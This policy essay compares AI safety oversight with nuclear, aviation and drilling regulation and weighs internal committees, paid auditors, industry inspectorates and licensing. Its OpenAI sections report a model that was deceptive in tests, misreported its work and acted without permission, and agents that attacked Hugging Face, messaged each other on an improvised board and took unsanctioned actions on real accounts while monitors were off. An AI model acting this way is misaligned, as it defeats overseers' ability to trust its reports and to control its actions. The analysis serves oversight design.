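The FAA had no promotional duty by then, so removing that duty was not enough to prevent this. Congress had changed the wording of the FAA's mission without changing who did the judging, which makes the case weak evidence against full structural separation. It is also one failure of a system that often worked. US airlines had no major crash between February 2009 and January 2025, while manufacturers certified much of their own work.

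Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act restored the FAA's power to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, gave those employees FAA advisers to consult, and set penalties for supervisors who interfere with their work. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and the agency must examine certain critical design features itself before it can delegate decisions about them. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX jets, and in September 2025 it let the company resume issuing some of them.

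A Boeing engineer who approves a part does so for the FAA, which can revoke that authority. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months and let it fly again only after approving a redesign. Testers at an American AI company may face the same pressure from managers and schedules, but they do not act for a regulator that could revoke their authority or keep a model out of use until it approved a fix.

### Governments that promote AI and assess it

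The AEC comparison fits some governments better than the companies. The clearest example is the EU AI Office, where a single head is responsible for both enforcing the AI Act and encouraging Europeans to develop and use AI. In 2026 the office appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, whose work covers "innovation and adoption" as well as testing models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

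The AEC licensed reactors that it had helped American companies develop. The AI Office may have less reason than the AEC did to overlook faults, because most of the strongest AI models come from outside Europe. It could still be lenient with a European developer, or with a foreign one whose models European businesses depend on.

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the center to test models for national security risks, under voluntary agreements with companies, and to represent American interests abroad by guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. The same office was therefore responsible for looking for dangers in American models and for defending the companies that made them.

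In Britain, a government department combines the two roles. In January 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took charge of a plan to expand the country's AI industry. It also housed the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models. The institute is a separate unit, much as the AEC's regulatory staff were after 1961, but the same minister was responsible for both the plan and the institute.

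The American and British bodies could not license a model or punish a company, so they lacked the regulatory half of a dual mandate. They are more like the AEC staff who worked on the accident study of 1964–65, whose findings could embarrass an industry that their superiors wanted to expand. So far the British institute has been willing to publish unwelcome results. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

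Some writers favor a dual mandate. Belfield proposes an international AI agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would promote research and share the benefits of AI while also checking that countries follow safety rules. Countries may refuse inspections unless they get something in return, which is a good argument for combining the two roles. But if the agency needed to keep its members, it would also have a reason to go easy on them.

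### What do writers on the nuclear analogy claim?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, arms races and treaties. A smaller and newer group looks at domestic safety regulation and treats the NRC and the FAA as possible models. In this group, several researchers want a single outside body with a clear mandate and deep technical expertise. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, as reactor owners must. Hatz also mentions proposals for private auditors under public supervision.

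Critics reply that the two technologies are too different to compare. A reactor does one thing in one place, while the same AI model can write software, give medical advice and help plan a crime. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies lead AI development. Software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster than regulators can respond. People also disagree much more about how dangerous AI is than they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

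Belfield partly answers this by noting that training the largest models takes enormous data centers full of specialized chips. He expects only five to ten companies to matter. He says some steps in making those chips involve only one to three firms, fewer than make many of the nuclear goods under international export controls. He admits that his proposals would be much less appealing if better algorithms let companies build powerful models with less computing power.

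Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. Nuclear history gives people concepts for describing a problem, examples of policies that failed, and evidence that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. She thinks learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful too. This is a fair defense of studying the history, but a weaker defense of copying an institution, because the differences matter a great deal when copying.

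Regulators already review private companies that own reactors and build airliners, so the critics' point that private companies lead AI is no objection to outside review. Their point about the variety of uses is a better objection, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, whereas the NRC can list the main ways a reactor might release radiation.

Another difference, Hatz notes, is that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to releasing a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The NRC can order an owner to shut down a reactor, and the European Commission can press a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers. But if the company has published the weights, people who have already downloaded them can keep using the model.

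## Which kinds of separation could be applied to AI companies?

AI companies could hand safety judgments to an internal safety body, outside auditors, an inspectorate run by the industry, or a public authority whose approval they need. Each option would take more control from the company than the one before. AI companies already have internal safety bodies, and six have promised to hire auditors. American nuclear utilities have answered to both an industry inspectorate and a licensing authority since 1979.

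The energy cases suggest that a reviewer needs its own experts, research and money, the legal power to stop a project, and protection from being fired for an unwelcome decision. Agencies that lacked one of these had problems even when they had others. The AEC's regulators employed good engineers, but those engineers could not order the experiments they needed. MMS inspectors could shut down a platform, but many had too little training to know when they should. The board that Congress created for the weapons sites had expert staff, but the Energy Secretary could reject its advice.

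### A safety body inside the company

OpenAI has reorganized its internal safety oversight several times. In May 2024, weeks after dismantling an earlier safety team, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Safety and Security Committee that he would lead himself (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The committee has since become more independent of him. In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a for-profit corporation overseen by a nonprofit, on terms set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board and can demand safeguards or halt a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticized the conversion, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's stated mission in safety decisions, not stockholders' profits.

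The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data. He said nobody at the company had objected.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside services when that could be unsafe, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026).

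Canceling a launch at such short notice was presumably expensive, so this is evidence that a company's own reviewers can stop a valuable product. It is weaker evidence that they would stop one that endangers outsiders, because commercial interest as well as safety favored shelving this model. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

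Three days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed programs for the safety team.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three believed that the company had put its own interests before safety. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the reasons two of them say they were given. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put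 in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work and had failed to remove it when she asked.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company with dangerous models has good reason to fire people who mishandle secrets, and the NRC disciplines its staff too, but a utility has no say in whether an NRC inspector keeps the job. OpenAI, by contrast, decided whether Korbak and Balesni had broken its rules after they had helped investigate its own accident. Even if the accusations were true, colleagues may now be less willing to talk to an outside investigator. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or their superiors, but it does not cover conversations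 with a private evaluator.

A head of safety backed by top management can block a release, as with the shelved model, but safety staff who lose that backing have little protection, as with the firings.

The board committee is supposed to make up for this but seems poorly equipped to. Not For Private Gain points out that its members are all part-time and that there is no public evidence of any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Two recently appointed directors run companies that are major OpenAI customers.

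The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show why the committee might need staff of its own. On June 27 OpenAI employees linked suspicious activity by the company's agents to a test in progress, but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed this kind of testing three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. In September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company when it had told the committee, and whether it had ever rejected the committee's recommendations.

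Competition can also lead a company to weaken its internal standards. OpenAI wrote in its framework that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). The NRC, by contrast, does not relax its rules for one utility because another is running a dangerous plant.

Internal reviewers are still worth having because they see a model months before anyone else. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on an improvised message board in May, and a team at the company noticed that month without understanding what it meant. An outside reviewer would have needed a permanent place inside the company to catch it that early. A company could strengthen internal review by letting the board committee hire and dismiss senior safety staff and by giving it a budget that managers can't cut. Anthropic has instead given a trust whose members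 own no stock in the company the power to elect a majority of its directors. Both ideas resemble the AEC's 1961 reform, which protected regulators from the head of development but left the same commissioners in charge of regulation and development.

### Auditors from outside

On December 3, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on deadlines for carrying out an accord they had signed with the White House in September. Each company should set up its own safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce by then a plan for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent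 board committee review compliance by that date.

All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which gives the auditors a reason to please them.

A simple calculation shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose an audit earns the auditor a profit of $1 million and a satisfied client will renew the contract four times. An honest but damaging report could then cost the auditor $4 million. If getting caught in a false report would cost $20 million in lost business elsewhere, lying pays unless the chance of getting caught is above

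$4 million / $20 million = 20%

If someone other than the audited company assigns and pays the auditors, they lose nothing by reporting honestly, and even a small chance of getting caught is enough to deter a false report.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of such a change in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state pollution regulator. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system that ran for two years. At those plants, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a common fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were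 accurate. The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors had therefore passed at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit, or 88%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

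Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, how they were paid and how closely anyone checked their work, so it can't show how much payment alone mattered. AI audits are also harder to check than smokestack tests, because two competent testers may disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, while an engineer can measure smoke again and compare the result with the legal limit. With only six companies to audit, an auditor would see the same clients repeatedly even if someone else made the assignments.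 The plants in Gujarat also had a reason to care about a bad report, because the regulator could close them.

Even so, the current accord looks much more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. The six companies could change that fairly cheaply by paying into a fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

Auditors also need access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that for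 AI.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover how a company makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. They would make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Several of the contributors work for organizations that test or insure AI companies and would gain from a larger market for audits. But the payment reform would limit their influence over who hires them, which makes that part more persuasive.

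Even without legal rights, an auditor can publish a detailed report on an accident that embarrassed its client, as METR did in August in its work for OpenAI. In an explanation of its testing program, OpenAI itself argued that outside testers protect it against "self-confirmation". But METR investigated because OpenAI invited it. The three dismissed employees worried that the company would use their firings to justify giving auditors less access or ending the work with METR.

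An auditor can't stop a release, either. Brundage and colleagues hope that government buyers and insurers will insist on audits, so that a company with a bad report would lose business. That might work for a company that needs those contracts, but a developer with a billion ordinary users could probably ignore a bad report. Audits also go out of date quickly because companies change their models all the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want continuous monitoring between the larger reviews.

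### Inspection by the rest of the industry

After the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities saw that one company's mistake could turn the public against all of them, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities. The team watches how people work and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but tells the chief executives of its member companies how the plants compare. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees found that executives worked hard to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers.

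They also have money at stake. The plant owners jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires its customers to belong to INPO, and a plant's INPO grade affects its premium. The Price-Anderson Act gives every owner a further interest in how the others behave. If an accident does more damage than the operator's own policy covers, all the owners have to contribute, up to about $158 million for each reactor. With about 95 reactors, that comes to

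95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion

INPO's inspectors are engineers who know how a good plant runs, expertise that MMS often lacked, but INPO can't close a plant. Rees recounts that INPO privately criticized the management of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania for years, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, promised improvements that it didn't make. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's directors bluntly that their executives had failed, and the top two executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, because executives knew that a regulator could step in if they ignored their peers.

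It is hard to say how much INPO improved safety, because the NRC tightened its oversight in the same years. INPO's inspectors did not catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse before 2002.

Peer inspection is less promising for AI companies than it was for utilities. In 1979 most utilities had local monopolies and lost nothing by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers, and few would let a rival's engineers look through their training methods. An institute could avoid this problem by relying on permanent staff instead of people on loan from the companies, though it would lose some current expertise. The companies would also need assurance that cooperating on safety did not violate antitrust law.

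OpenAI has promised to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support". Standards alone would do much less than the nuclear industry's INPO, which inspects plants, compares them and can affect a company's insurance. The oil industry set up its safety center inside its own lobby group, and companies can drill without joining. An AI institute could easily end up with the same weaknesses if no regulator backed it.

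In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that an insurer could do much of the inspecting. But insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for an accident, so it improves safety only if the insurer's supervision outweighs that effect. Trout expects the best results from a single specialized insurer that covers a few major developers for catastrophes only, ideally one they own jointly. Companies are unlikely to create such an insurer voluntarily, so Trout recommends a law that requires the coverage and prevents a developer from meeting the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

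Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. The proposal is attractive because it would give rivals a shared reason to want strict inspection, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators. If each of six developers had to contribute up to $3 billion after any one of them caused a disaster, each would have a financial stake in the others' safety, and the fund would be a little larger than the nuclear one. But an insurer has no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price, and no premium could reflect the full cost of an accident too large for either the insurer or the developers to pay for.

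### A public body that must approve

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke those licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, also asked the Senate for an independent oversight organization, and for mandatory outside testing before and after a company deploys a model. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

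The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Developers would be prohibited from deploying a model without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The department has supercomputers and thousands of scientists, so its evaluators would have expertise and research of their own. But the department also promotes AI. In November 2025 President Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. The bill would therefore have the department that inherited the AEC's promotional role both promote and regulate AI.

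China comes closest to approving models in advance. Companies there must pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. Much of the assessment concerns the political content of a model's output, so it tells us little about how well a government could judge whether a model is dangerous. China's system does show that a country can require permission and still have a large AI industry.

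The American government has chosen a much weaker arrangement. Under an order of June 2026, companies can give national security agencies early access to their most capable models for a 30-day review. The review is voluntary and the government has no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with the companies. In August 2026 it disclosed that, during its cybersecurity tests, agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real accounts and services outside the test, according to Representative Casar's office. The institute can't require companies to give its testers access or act on what they find.

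Parliament or Congress could give a public evaluator a legal right to examine models without giving it a veto. The evaluator could then choose which models to test and publish its results, and a company could not end the arrangement after an unfavorable report. This would be easier to pass than licensing, and the evaluator's mistakes would do less damage. Congress created a similar arrangement for the nuclear weapons sites in 1988, leaving the final decision to the Department of Energy. The right would help more if another body, such as a court or a licensing authority, had to act on the findings.

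A full licensing authority would also need money. Suppose it cost as much as the NRC, which proposed a budget of $892.3 million for 2027, and that the six companies in the White House accord paid for it equally. Each would owe about

$892.3 million / 6 ≈ $149 million

a year. Large developers could afford that, but each would be paying a sixth of the authority's budget. An authority that negotiated its fees would be reluctant to offend any of them, so the law would have to set the amounts.

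To protect the authority's leaders from dismissal, Congress could give them fixed terms, as it did at the NRC, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can probably remove them anyway. That ruling concerns the president's power over federal officials, so New York or California could still create a commission whose members the governor may remove only for cause. However, Congress could override the state law that created the commission.

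| | Internal safety body | Hired auditor | Industry inspectorate | Public licensing authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experts | Yes, employed by the company | Yes, but there are few so far | Permanent staff, with some on loan from members | Only if it can compete with companies for staff |
| Own research | The company decides | Limited by access and the contract | Members can share the cost | Needs computing power of its own |
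| Own money | The company's budget | The client's fees, unless companies use a common fund | Members' dues | Taxes, or fees set by law |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, if the board or managers support it | No | No, though an insurer can raise premiums | Yes |
| Protection from dismissal | Little | Little, unless someone else assigns auditors | No single member can fire the staff | Good for civil servants, doubtful for federal commissioners |

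### Do only the companies know enough?

AI companies hold much of the knowledge that a licensing authority would need, and they pay staff far more than governments do. A regulator that can't understand an application may approve whatever it receives or refuse anything unfamiliar. MMS had this trouble with oil wells, even though the technology was much better understood than AI is.

But a reviewer doesn't need to know how to build a model. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules for it. That division of skills would suit a system like the North Sea's, in which the developer has to make the case for safety and the authority looks for gaps. The authority would need a few very good people more than a large staff.

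Insiders miss things too. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI did not realize for a week that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, and found out only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI's monitors for reading its models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved. An outsider with modest technical knowledge could have asked whether the monitors were on.

Borrowing staff from the companies would bring in expertise faster, but it would also recreate the problem MMS had at Lake Charles, where inspectors and oil workers were friends and sometimes future colleagues. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce that risk but make recruitment harder. Separation achieves little if the new authority has to rely on the companies for every judgment, so the shortage of experts is probably the best reason to start with an evaluator and add the power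 to refuse a license later.

### Can a license keep up with the models?

The NRC is supposed to decide on a reactor design within 18 months. A company that released a new model every three months would have six models waiting by the time the first decision came, and most would already be obsolete. Companies also change their models after release.

Detailed rules also go out of date, and Schuett and colleagues point out that outdated rules can encourage companies to tick boxes instead of thinking about the danger. But the companies' own rules have the same weakness. OpenAI's framework left out the safeguards needed at the "critical" level of danger and promised to add them before any model reached that level. In August 2026 the company announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached it in hacking, and the safeguards were still unwritten. OpenAI considered the original framework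 obsolete for such systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

An authority could license the developer instead of reviewing every model from scratch. The company would have to show that its testing, security and monitoring were good enough, and keep inspectors on site, as nuclear plants do. It would then only have to notify the authority of ordinary updates. The authority would decide separately on any model that was trained with far more computation than the last one or had crossed a capability threshold. The license would also have to cover training and internal testing, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

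This would reduce the delay but make some mistakes more likely. A developer with good procedures can still build a dangerous model, and a regulator that trusts the developer might check the model less closely. The NRC inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered the owner a good performer.

AI companies can also wait longer than they sometimes suggest. OpenAI suspended its largest training run in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, restarted it on August 28, and abandoned a planned release a month later. A company that pauses alone worries that its rivals will catch up. A licensing rule would at least impose similar delays on every developer in the country, though not on those abroad.

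### What would a delay cost?

A licensing authority responsible only for safety would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful model. It might delay models that could help doctors or scientists, and few people would notice what they had missed. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have made a similar complaint about that agency for decades, and Congress partly accepted it in 2024.

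How serious the problem is depends mainly on how long reviews take. Suppose a new model would add $10 billion a year in benefits over the models people already have, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A 30-day review would cost

$10 billion × 30/365 ≈ $0.8 billion

so it would be worth doing if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.08 percentage points, about 1 in 1,200. An 18-month review would cost $15 billion and would have to lower the chance by 1.5 percentage points, or 1 in 67. These figures are only illustrative, but a short review is much easier to justify than a long one, and a review that never finds anything isn't worth even a month.

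Congress could require the authority to decide by a deadline and to publish its estimate of the benefits it was delaying. But if missing the deadline meant automatic approval, the companies would gain from slowing the review, and an understaffed authority would approve models it had not examined. A deadline that the authority could extend once, with published reasons, would be safer.

Another agency, such as the Commerce Department, could also file evidence on how a delayed model would help patients or businesses, and the licensing authority would have to answer it in public. The companies would make the same case, and they have more money than anyone who would argue against them. The licensing authority would therefore hear about the benefits of AI even if Congress did not give it a promotional role.
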